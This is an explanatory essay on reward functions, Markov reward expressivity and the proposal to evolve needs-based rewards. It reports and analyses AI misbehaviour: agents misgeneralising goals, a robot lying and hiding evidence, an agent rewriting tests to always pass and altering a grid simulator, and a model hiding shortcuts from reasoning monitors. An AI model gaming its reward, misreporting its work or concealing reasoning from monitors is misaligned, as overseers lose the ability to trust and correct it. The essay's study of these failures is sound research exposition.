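# Human values as reward functions, and the proposal to evolve needs-based rewards instead

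## Reward functions, tasks and the argument for evolved needs

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine to make a series of decisions. The machine acts, a rule called the reward function turns the result into a number, and a learning procedure adjusts the machine so that higher numbers become more likely. Somebody has to supply the reward function before training can start. This is easy for chess, where a win can score one point and a loss zero. It is much harder for a task such as keeping a house in order, which people understand but would struggle to write out, and harder still for values such as fairness or kindness.

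Some writers conclude that human concepts of tasks and values do not fit into reward functions, and they look to animals for an alternative. Hunger, cold and fear, which natural selection shaped over many generations, lead a young fox to hunt without any definition of hunting. These writers propose similarly giving machines needs, such as a need for energy, placing them in a series of simulated worlds, and using selection to find the rewards.

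### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setting as a loop between an agent and an environment. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the reward function returns a number $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's way of choosing an action in each state is its policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network. Because this reward depends only on the current state and action, it is called a Markov reward.

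"Reward is enough" (2021), a paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, gives the example of a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. The state includes the plates, the crumbs, the people in the room and the robot's arm. An action might be a movement or a spoken sentence. The reward at each step might be the share of surfaces and utensils that are clean.

A robot that cared only about the present step would never cross the room to fetch a cloth, so training aims at a longer sum, the discounted return:

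$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The quicker route therefore has a slightly higher return. With $\gamma$ below 1, the sum also stays finite when the task has no end. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the agent's own choices.

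Designers also specify the discount factor $\gamma$, which is easy to overlook. An agent's effective horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so with $\gamma$ at 0.95 and ten steps per second, it is about two seconds. A kitchen robot with that horizon might learn to wipe a table, but it probably wouldn't learn to talk children out of making a mess, because the benefit comes so much later that it is discounted to almost nothing.

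Silver and colleagues argue that, to maximise cleanliness, their robot must tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where things are, handle them, predict future mess from conversation and talk to young children to encourage them to be less messy. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, quotes the passage and replies that the robot could also get rid of the household. Silver and colleagues' general hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent that acts in its environment to maximise reward. They conclude that reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that researchers study in animals and machines.

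This hypothesis is about where abilities come from, and it leaves open which reward a household should want. Silver and colleagues themselves suggest several rewards for the kitchen robot, as Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough*. These include healthy eating by the robot's user, the user's positive feedback, and some measure of the user's endorphin levels, and they would train very different robots.

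### The reward in training and the goal that results

The formula for the return specifies what the training procedure optimizes, but not necessarily what the trained agent pursues. In common methods, when an action turns out better than expected, the procedure changes the policy network so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. The finished network need not compute the reward at all. Training strengthens whatever coincided with reward, and several things usually coincide with it in any given set of training situations.

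Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents ran just as skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score on every training level, and the agents had learned to go right.

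Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that fits the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. It differs from a loss of ability, where the agent stops acting competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, the agent shared its world with an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a loss of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent competently followed that bot and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. This was goal misgeneralisation, and it left the agent with a worse score than doing nothing would have.

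Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour. They credit an agent with a goal when its behaviour amounts to carrying out some task well. The network need not contain a representation of that task or anything like a desire for it. They also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, so that incompetence is not mistaken for a wrong goal.

When two goals earn the same reward throughout training, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target's colour but not its shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found roughly the opposite in different mazes, where shape tended to count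 for more than colour. They trained 108 agents, most of them on one target object first and a different one afterwards, and then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. In about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had held back, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Values from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for colours and shapes that the second target did not have. These are toy mazes, but the results are a reason to look at an agent's whole training history, not only at the reward in force when training ended.

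More varied training helps. Agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the CoinRun training levels put it in a random place, but the researchers knew which coincidence to break up. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a method that depends less on such knowledge. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return available. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur in a policy that approximately maximises expected return, but not in one that approximately minimises worst-case expected regret. In grid-world tests, existing methods that choose training environments by regret were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find a policy that the proof covers.

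### What it means to capture a value

The sentence "human values can be captured in a reward function" can express three different claims, referred to here as *representation*, *specification* and *adoption*. People who argue about the sentence don't always have the same claim in mind.

Representation is a mathematical matter. It means that some reward function exists that ranks ways of behaving as the person would, even if nobody knows what the function is. Sutton had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) state this hypothesis exactly and distinguish it from the later "Reward is enough" hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories of what an agent observes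 and does. A reward function expresses the goal if it always ranks any two policies as those preferences do.

Specification is the claim that people can find such a function and supply it, either by writing it as code or by fitting it to data. Byrnes (2022), in *The technical alignment problem*, imagines a team with a 700-page book of philosophy on what it means for a machine to act ethically. He thinks nobody knows how to translate that book into code that outputs a reward, and he kept this assessment in his January 2026 revision. People do produce reward functions all the time. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, these are rarely perfect, and they often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, someone who wants a clean kitchen might reward a robot for running the dishwasher, which gives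 the robot a reason to wash plates that are already clean. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent scores well on the reward as written but fails the task its designers intended.

Adoption is the claim that an agent trained on the right reward comes to hold the corresponding values as its own goals. It fails through goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a different goal despite being trained on the right reward.

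CoinRun shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. A suitable reward existed and the designers wrote it down correctly, but the agents still did not adopt the goal. The kitchen robot might fail at an earlier step. There could be a function that ranks its possible behaviour exactly as the family would, but no practical way to find it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that failures can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from the imperfect version. Much of the AI safety literature uses "outer alignment" for specification and "inner alignment" for adoption. Byrnes finds this division a good starting point but doubts that the two problems will have unrelated solutions.

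### Selection outside, learning inside

The comparison with animals involves two processes that run at different speeds. The slow one, or outer loop, is selection across generations. Animals differ in their genes, and the genes of those that leave more offspring spread. Fitness is the measure by which selection keeps or discards variants, and for animals it is reproductive success. The fast process, or inner loop, is learning within a single animal's lifetime. The animal learns from rewards that its genes have built in, such as the relief of eating when hungry.

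The two loops have different goals. Vamplew and colleagues stress that evolution optimises for one thing, while the animal it produces has to balance many, including hunger, thirst, social bonds and sex. Even a single nutrient can involve several signals. For salt, these come from taste receptors, ingestion, and detectors that respond to the concentration of the blood. Reproduction need not be one of the animal's goals, because it results from pursuing the others. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the same gap with humans, who tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. They attribute this partly to such substitutes being simpler to pursue and bringing rewards more often.

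Byrnes distinguishes two ways to carry this picture over to machines, "evolution from scratch" and "genome = ML code". In "evolution from scratch", the outer loop is itself the training process, an automated search that plays the role of evolution and produces the learning agent. In "genome = ML code", the genome corresponds to the program that engineers write, which includes the reward function. The reward function plays the role of an animal's innate drives, and training corresponds to a lifetime. The proposal to evolve needs combines parts of both. The reward function still plays the role of innate drives, but it is produced by selection instead of being written by engineers. An outer loop would create many agents with different reward functions, an inner loop would train each agent, and the reward functions of the fittest agents would pass, with small changes, to the next generation.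 A reward function produced this way is an evolved reward.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for evolving needs-based rewards has no standard statement. The version below is a reconstruction from points made in research papers and forum posts, often by people who draw other conclusions from them.

1. Human concepts of tasks cannot be put directly into a reward function.
2. Animals acquire rich behaviour from rewards tied to their needs, and selection found those rewards.
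3. Designers can reproduce this process with environments and selection.
4. The agents that result would be ones people can live with.

Conclusion: designers should evolve needs-based rewards instead of writing task rewards.

A need, in this argument, is an internal variable that an agent must keep within limits to go on functioning. For the kitchen robot, this could be its battery charge or motor temperature. Under the proposal, the designers would build a curriculum of environments rather than write a reward for cleanliness. The curriculum would be an ordered series of training worlds, each building on abilities from earlier ones. The designers would arrange the later worlds so that a robot that keeps a kitchen in order also keeps itself charged. Selection would favour reward functions under which robots learned to do this. The robot would then clean because its needs depend on it, much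 as the fox hunts.

The meaning of premise 1 depends on whether "captured" means represented or specified. If it means represented, the premise is that no suitable reward function exists, which mathematics can confirm or refute for a given class of tasks and rewards. If it means specified, the premise is that people cannot produce the function, which has to be judged from actual attempts. The word "directly" also leaves open a third option, which is to fit a reward function to human choices or ratings instead of writing it by hand or evolving it.

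One can accept or reject each of the four premises independently. Byrnes comes close to premise 1 when writing about the 700-page book, but he calls it a terrible idea, from the standpoint of accidents, to build a highly capable machine that values its own preservation for its own sake. Vamplew and colleagues supply much of the biology behind premise 2, and use it to argue for rewards made of several numbers instead of one. A biologist could accept all of that biology and still think premise 3 hopeless, believing that no simulated world will be rich enough or no computer fast enough. Premise 4, which resembles a forum proposal for computational homeostasis, is also independent of the others. Selection might work exactly as planned and produce capable robots that keep their batteries full, but nobody would want to eat in the kitchen where they work.

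## Expressible tasks: what a reward function can represent

If premise 1 is a claim about representation, it means that some tasks have no suitable reward function, however skilled the designer. Researchers have proved this for Markov rewards. But whether a reward function can express a task depends on what the state includes, and adding a little memory to the state is often enough to make the task expressible.

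### Three ways to define a task

If a task is a single fixed policy, with one right action in every state, a suitable reward function always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the function can give +1 for the right action and −1 for any other. But a designer who could list the right action in every state would have little need to train an agent.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used richer definitions. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and a learning agent, Bob, whom she can influence only through reward. Alice's task can take three forms:

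- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice sorts Bob's possible policies into good and bad. The reward must give every good policy a higher expected return than every bad one.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some policies as excellent, some as tolerable and some as ones to avoid. She need not rank them all.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or else to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

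Abel and colleagues proved that each form of task includes some that no Markov reward captures. In one example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. If the state records only the robot's position, no reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

### Two forks

A smaller example shows what goes wrong. At every meal, a robot lays two places at a table, one after the other, and puts each fork to the left or the right of the plate. The family doesn't mind which side it chooses, as long as both forks are on the same side. There are two states, place 1 and place 2, and two actions, $L$ and $R$. The robot alternates between the places whichever action it takes, and the state records only which place it is at.

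Let $d_1 = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots$ be the discounted number of visits to place 1, and $d_2 = \gamma + \gamma^3 + \dots$ the same for place 2. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, these are about 5.26 and 4.74. A policy that takes action $x$ at place 1 and action $y$ at place 2 has the return

$$V(x,y) = d_1 R(1,x) + d_2 R(2,y)$$

Adding the returns of the two matching policies gives

$$V(L,L) + V(R,R) = d_1\,[R(1,L)+R(1,R)] + d_2\,[R(2,L)+R(2,R)]$$

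The values of the two mismatched policies, $V(L,R) + V(R,L)$, add up to the same total. If both matching policies were better than both mismatched ones, $V(L,L) + V(R,R)$ would have to be larger, so no reward function can express the family's wish. The designer could make $(L,L)$ the best policy by giving a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, but $(R,R)$, which the family likes just as much, would then have the lowest return.

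Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite task, which requires different actions in the two states. They also show that the result still holds if the designer chooses another discount factor or changes how one state leads to the next.

A reward function can represent this task if the state also records where the robot put the previous fork. The reward is then 1 whenever the new fork goes on the same side, and 0 otherwise. The first fork has nothing to match, so its reward is 0. Both matching policies now have a discounted return of $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, and both mismatched policies have a return of 0. This is still a Markov reward, because it depends only on the current state and action. In a real kitchen the designer might not need to add this memory to the state, since the first fork would be visible to the robot's camera.

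### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that takes a task and an environment and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that there is none. It uses the same fact as the fork proof: a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights are the discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure works as follows:

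1. Compute the weights for each acceptable policy.
2. Compute them for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return at least $\epsilon$ lower, with $\epsilon$ as large as possible.

Step 3 is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If the largest possible $\epsilon$ is zero, no reward function of this kind exists. The procedure can ignore bad policies beyond the fringe because each is worse than some fringe policy. Changing such a policy one state at a time, with an improvement at each change, eventually leads to the best policy, and this sequence must include a fringe policy.

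To use the procedure, the designer needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. Even an environment with only 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies to sort. The procedure can determine whether a reward exists in a small, known environment, but it doesn't give the designer a practical way to write one for a kitchen.

Abel and colleagues tested whether reward functions could express random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 such tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not rare, but people seldom want a random collection of policies, so we can infer little from these shares about how many human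 tasks are expressible.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked what preferences must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. Their preferences apply to histories and to gambles over histories, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. They proved that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

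- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B still does so when both come as part of a gamble with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
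- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Together they guarantee a utility function $u$, which gives every history a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The fifth axiom lets this number break down into rewards for single steps:

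$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is a step, consisting of an observation and an action, and $t \cdot h$ is $t$ followed by the history $h$. The discount factor can vary from step to step.

The fork task violates the fifth axiom. The better direction at place 2 is whichever one was taken at place 1, so the first step can reverse the preference between left and right. The axiom allows the first step only to weaken a preference or leave it unchanged.

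If the reward can depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough. The designer can set the reward at each step to the resulting change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, and these rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. But the agent then has to remember its whole history. With only two actions, there are more than a billion possible action sequences of length 30, and an agent that treated each as a separate state would have almost no chance to learn from repetition.

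Usually only a small part of the history matters. A reward machine tracks just enough of the past to make the reward Markov again, so that standard learning methods work. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes an agent that mines ore and takes it to a marketplace, where it earns 1 if it collected gold on the way and 1.1 if it collected platinum. The machine has to remember the metal but not the route. For the forks, it would have to remember one side. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats preferences over full histories and preferences over an additional state in a common framework.

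### Promises, fairness and risk

Many human values concern how an outcome came about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions the wish to keep a promise and the value people place on a coherent life story. A robot that gives Ben the last slice of cake breaks a promise if it had promised the slice to Anna, but the plates look the same either way. A Markov reward can reflect this difference if the state includes a record of promises.

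A preference for fairness can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a parent has one slice of cake and two children, and doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand the slice to either. Independence implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either outcome.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result that covers this case. They consider rules that rank policies by several rewards at once, such as a rule that uses only the lowest expected reward. With one reward for each child, giving the cake to either child scores 0 under this rule, and tossing a coin scores ½. Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum with fixed weights. Under any weighted sum, the coin toss scores the average of the two alternatives,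 so it can't beat both.

The parent can still satisfy independence if "Anna got the cake after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "Anna got the cake". A reward function could then give extra reward for the toss, if its input includes the toss. But if designers can redescribe outcomes whenever a preference breaks an axiom, they can make nearly any behaviour fit the axioms, and the reward hypothesis holds only because it rules out very little.

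Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards also can't represent risk aversion in general. In their example, someone may prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model such caution with a utility function in which each extra unit counts for less. Markov rewards can't generally be adjusted this way, because when the discount factor is at least 0.5, any two that rank all possible trajectories alike have returns that differ only by a constant and a change of scale. Silver and colleagues had written, in a passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote, that a single reward signal can represent risk-averse preferences.

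A reward function can express this risk aversion once the state includes the total earned so far. Ignoring discounting, the designer can set each reward to the increase in the square root of that total. The reliable 5 is then worth 2.24, and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average. Bowling and colleagues discuss another kind of risk aversion, a penalty for variable returns. This penalty violates their fifth axiom, and they fix the problem in the same way, by enlarging the state.

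The state may even have to record time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concerns goals with different discount rates. If one family member uses a discount factor of 0.5 and another uses 0.9, and their wishes count equally now, the patient member's wishes will count for about 357 times as much ten steps later. A reward function that combines their wishes must therefore depend at least on how much time has passed.

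### Rights and strict priorities

Some people regard certain acts as so bad that no amount of convenience could justify even a small chance of them, which violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this attitude as an axiom called "Safety First", under which any gamble with a chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe gamble. The paper shows that representing such preferences takes two numbers rather than one. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary.

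A designer could instead attach a large penalty to the forbidden outcome. With a penalty of 1,000, a robot will accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of that outcome for any benefit above 0.1. In a finite and fully known world, a large enough penalty leads to the same best policy as strict priority. But the designer has to know in advance how small the differences in risk can be, and the ranking of other policies can still be wrong. Skalse and Abate care about this ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy.

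A robot that gave safety strict priority would never boil water if it could leave the kettle cold, because boiling water always carries some risk of scalding somebody. Most people accept such small risks, so a limit on risk seems closer to what they want.

Limits can break the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. To see how, suppose a family with a dishwashing robot will accept at most a 10% chance of a broken glass each evening. Careful washing saves them 4 minutes with a 5% risk, and fast washing saves 10 minutes with a 20% risk, so they choose careful washing. Now let a coin flip decide whether the robot washes up at all. Careful washing saves 2 minutes on average and fast washing saves 5, but the overall risk from fast washing is now 10%, which is within the limit, so under the same rule they would choose fast washing. Most families would find that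 silly, since the coin does nothing to protect the glasses once the robot starts. In this case the axiom looks sensible, and the rule may be at fault.

Designers can also keep obligations out of the reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses a partial ranking of moral reasons to handle trade-offs between obligations, and proposes enforcing moral constraints with a shield, a filter that blocks forbidden actions. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adjusts the policy directly until it meets an obligation, without changing the reward function. In one of its experiments, an agent that had a shield but learned only from reward never learned to avoid the states the shield kept it out of, so it would be safe only as long as the shield worked.

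### Goods that people cannot compare

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Tan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, the person would prefer whichever one came with an extra $100. For many people, the $100 wouldn't decide it. Ordinary numbers can't represent this, because adding any positive amount to one of two equal numbers makes it larger.

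How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. If the options are finite, a designer can always assign them numbers that agree with every comparison the person does make and fill the gaps arbitrarily. The robot would never act against a stated preference, but it would treat a dilemma as an easy choice whenever one number was larger, even though it should perhaps have asked the person. Tan and colleagues suggest rewards with several components, or utilities given as ranges, partly because these leave hard choices visible.

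Even with a separate reward for each value, an agent can't tell from the rewards alone what to do when one option is kinder and the other more honest. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers an agent with these two commitments and no fixed rate of exchange between them. By looking more closely at the different ways to carry out an action, the agent may find one that is both kinder and more honest. If it doesn't, it has to choose on some basis other than the two commitments.

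Weighted sums can also miss compromises that people want, as Vamplew and colleagues point out. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and quiet. For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced plan scores 4 and one of the extreme plans scores at least 5, so a weighted sum will never choose the balanced plan. A single reward based on the lower of the two scores in each outcome would choose it, so the failure comes from the weighted sum, not from using one number.

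### Keeping options open

People also care about what could happen, even if it never does. A guest should be able to leave the house, whether or not she wants to. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal, and their main example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. They prove that every modal task has an ordinary reward function in any given environment, but that no single reward function works in all environments unless the modal part makes no real difference.

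A designer might want to penalise a robot for entering a pantry whose door locks behind it. In the house next door, the pantry has no lock, and the penalty would be a mistake. If the state records only that the robot is in the pantry, the same reward function can't be right in both houses. In a related theorem, Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that suits them all.

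This is probably the best mathematical support for premise 1. A person who understands "don't get trapped" can apply it in a house they have never seen, but a reward tied to particular states has to change for each building. Including the lock in the state would help only if the designer had thought of locks.

### How much of premise 1 survives

The mathematics supports premise 1 only for a single Markov reward and a fixed description of the state. It doesn't support the general claim that human tasks have no reward function, because any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms have one if the reward can depend on enough of the past. The hardest cases are strict priorities and goods that people can't compare, where several numbers can preserve information that a single number loses.

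Designers have many alternatives to a single Markov reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list several alternatives that can express more than Markov rewards, including constraints, lexicographic rewards and small programs that compute the reward. They think the question of which axioms a goal should satisfy is still open. Skalse and Abate note that learning algorithms already exist for some tasks in each of the classes they studied.

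None of this favours evolved rewards over written ones. If no Markov reward expresses the fork task, evolution can't find one either. Survival needs may also be hard to express as rewards. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that a need with a lethal limit is a condition to satisfy, not a quantity to maximise, and that maximising a single expected reward can't represent a goal such as gathering food within a fixed budget of risk. Extra memory or several reward signals might help an evolved agent, but a designer could add those by hand. Premise 1 favours evolution only if it is a claim about specification, meaning that suitable reward functions exist but people can't find them.

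## Written rewards: the gap between a concept and its measurement

A written reward is a reward that people specify directly as code or a formula. The code can use only the signals that reach it, such as camera images, test results or a user's button presses. If a family wants an honest robot, a programmer has to replace the concept of honesty with something the code can detect. Under the specification reading of premise 1, people can't do this well enough.

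### Lying and getting caught

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares "negative reward for lying" with "negative reward for getting caught lying". In practice these are the same rule, even though the first sounds sensible and the second sounds likely to teach deceit. The program can apply the penalty only when something detects the lie.

Suppose the kitchen robot breaks a glass and can blame the cat. Lying avoids the 1-point penalty for the glass, but a detected lie carries a 10-point penalty. If the chance of detection is $p$, lying changes the expected reward by $1 - 10p$, which is a gain whenever $p$ is below 0.1. The robot can avoid the larger penalty by telling the truth, or it can lower $p$ by pushing the pieces under the fridge. Raising the penalty for a detected lie to 100 points would make lying worthwhile less often, but it would also make hiding the evidence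 more valuable to a robot that still lies.

In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. He thinks this describes almost every reward function in the research literature, and he expects capable agents trained on such rewards to learn that breaking rules unnoticed is worthwhile. He thinks human social drives differ because they depend partly on what a person is thinking. For example, imagining a friend's approval can feel good.

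One apparent remedy is to penalise an agent's dishonest reasoning as well as its dishonest acts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did something like this by accident. In one training run, Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

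*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to shortcuts appeared. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the number that the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

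The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. But the direction of the change is what one would expect from Byrnes's example. A penalty meant for shortcuts worked partly as a penalty for mentioning them. Google now avoids training directly against its monitors, to keep the model's reasoning useful for spotting misbehaviour, according to a passage of the report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

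### Loopholes and patches

Shortcuts like these are a form of specification gaming, and Byrnes gives two standard examples in which the reward function worked exactly as written. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent got a high score by circling to hit targets instead of finishing the race. A programming agent that earns points for passing tests can replace the tests with code that always reports success.

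Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples are harmless and that designers can usually fix the reward once they notice the problem. They are more worried about a future agent that manages software for an electricity grid. In their example, the agent is rewarded for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid both changes, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

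In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) explains why forbidding bad methods one at a time may not be enough. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed a machine that recognises happiness from people's faces, voices and body language and acts to produce as much of it as possible. Such a machine could score highest by building vast numbers of cheap mechanical dolls with happy faces, a flaw that Hibbard later acknowledged. If the designers require real humans, the machine might drug people. If the designers then forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each patch removes one method, but the machine still maximises the same measure of happiness and will look for the closest remaining method.

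The gap between a concept and its measurement is more serious when the agent can find more ways to exploit it. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dust might learn to tip out its bin and collect the same dust again. A sensor on the bin would probably prevent this, but it would be much less reliable if the robot could also earn reward by ordering more dust to collect.

### Where the constraints come from

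Glukhov uses the kitchen robot to make a related objection. A person who already knows what is bad has to supply the constraints that stop the robot from harming the household, because Glukhov sees no way to derive them from "cleanliness". Trial and error is a poor way to learn them, since the robot would have to do the damage first. Even the positive side of the task needs human help, such as examples of a spotless glass.

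If the family gets a parakeet or a baby starts to walk after the robot arrives, somebody has to check whether the old constraints still work and write new ones if they don't. The more the robot can do, the more constraints it needs. It may be destructive if it has too few, but too many determine most of what it does and leave little for it to learn.

Glukhov is right that written rewards depend heavily on the designer's concepts. But this alone doesn't show that designers can't supply what is missing. Parents need to give a babysitter only a few rules because the babysitter already knows that children matter more than clean floors. The difficulty for written rewards is that the program starts with none of this background.

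Evolving the robot's needs would still depend on people, because someone would have to decide whether robots that trample parakeets do well in the training worlds.

### Incentives that one signal cannot provide

Sometimes a designer knows exactly what behaviour they want but can't find a reward that teaches it. Byrnes (2021) gives the example of a songbird in *Reward Is Not Enough*, a post that shares its main title with Glukhov's paper. The bird's brain already contains a circuit that judges how good a song sounds. The bird has to learn from its rewards both how to sing and how to divide its day between practising and finding food.

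To teach a bird to sing, the reward should be higher when the song sounds better. This conflicts with making the bird practise enough, because a bad singer needs more practice than a good one, so practice should be more rewarding when the song sounds worse. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improves slowly would get little reward from practising even when it should continue. Rewarding whatever serves the thought "I want to be able to sing well" would require a mechanism that could find this thought in the bird's brain, and most birds probably can't think it.

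According to Byrnes, evolution solved this with two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, and the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the singing is poor. He suspects that advanced AI will also need separate signals, for example one for making plans and another for talking honestly to people, though he has no specific design.

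The songbird example only partly supports premise 1. In principle, a bird with a long enough horizon could learn from song quality alone that practice today leads to better songs later. Byrnes claims that some incentives can't *feasibly* come from a reward, and a delay of weeks would indeed make this kind of learning very slow. But designers who recognise the conflict can write two signals themselves.

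His other example, "Don't die", is closer to the proposal for needs-based rewards. A penalty for dying comes too late for an animal to learn from it. Hunger and pain come while the animal can still act, so they can partly replace the rule. An agent in a simulator can die thousands of times and learn from each death, but a robot in a real kitchen needs an earlier warning. This is a good reason to reward a robot for keeping its battery charged, but not yet a reason to evolve that reward, since a programmer can write it in one line.

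### Complex and fragile values

The broadest argument against written rewards is that people care about too many things. Soares attributes it to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2011 that human values are complex and fragile. They are complex because no simple principle generates all of them, and fragile because getting one wrong, such as respect for freedom, can destroy nearly all the value of an outcome.

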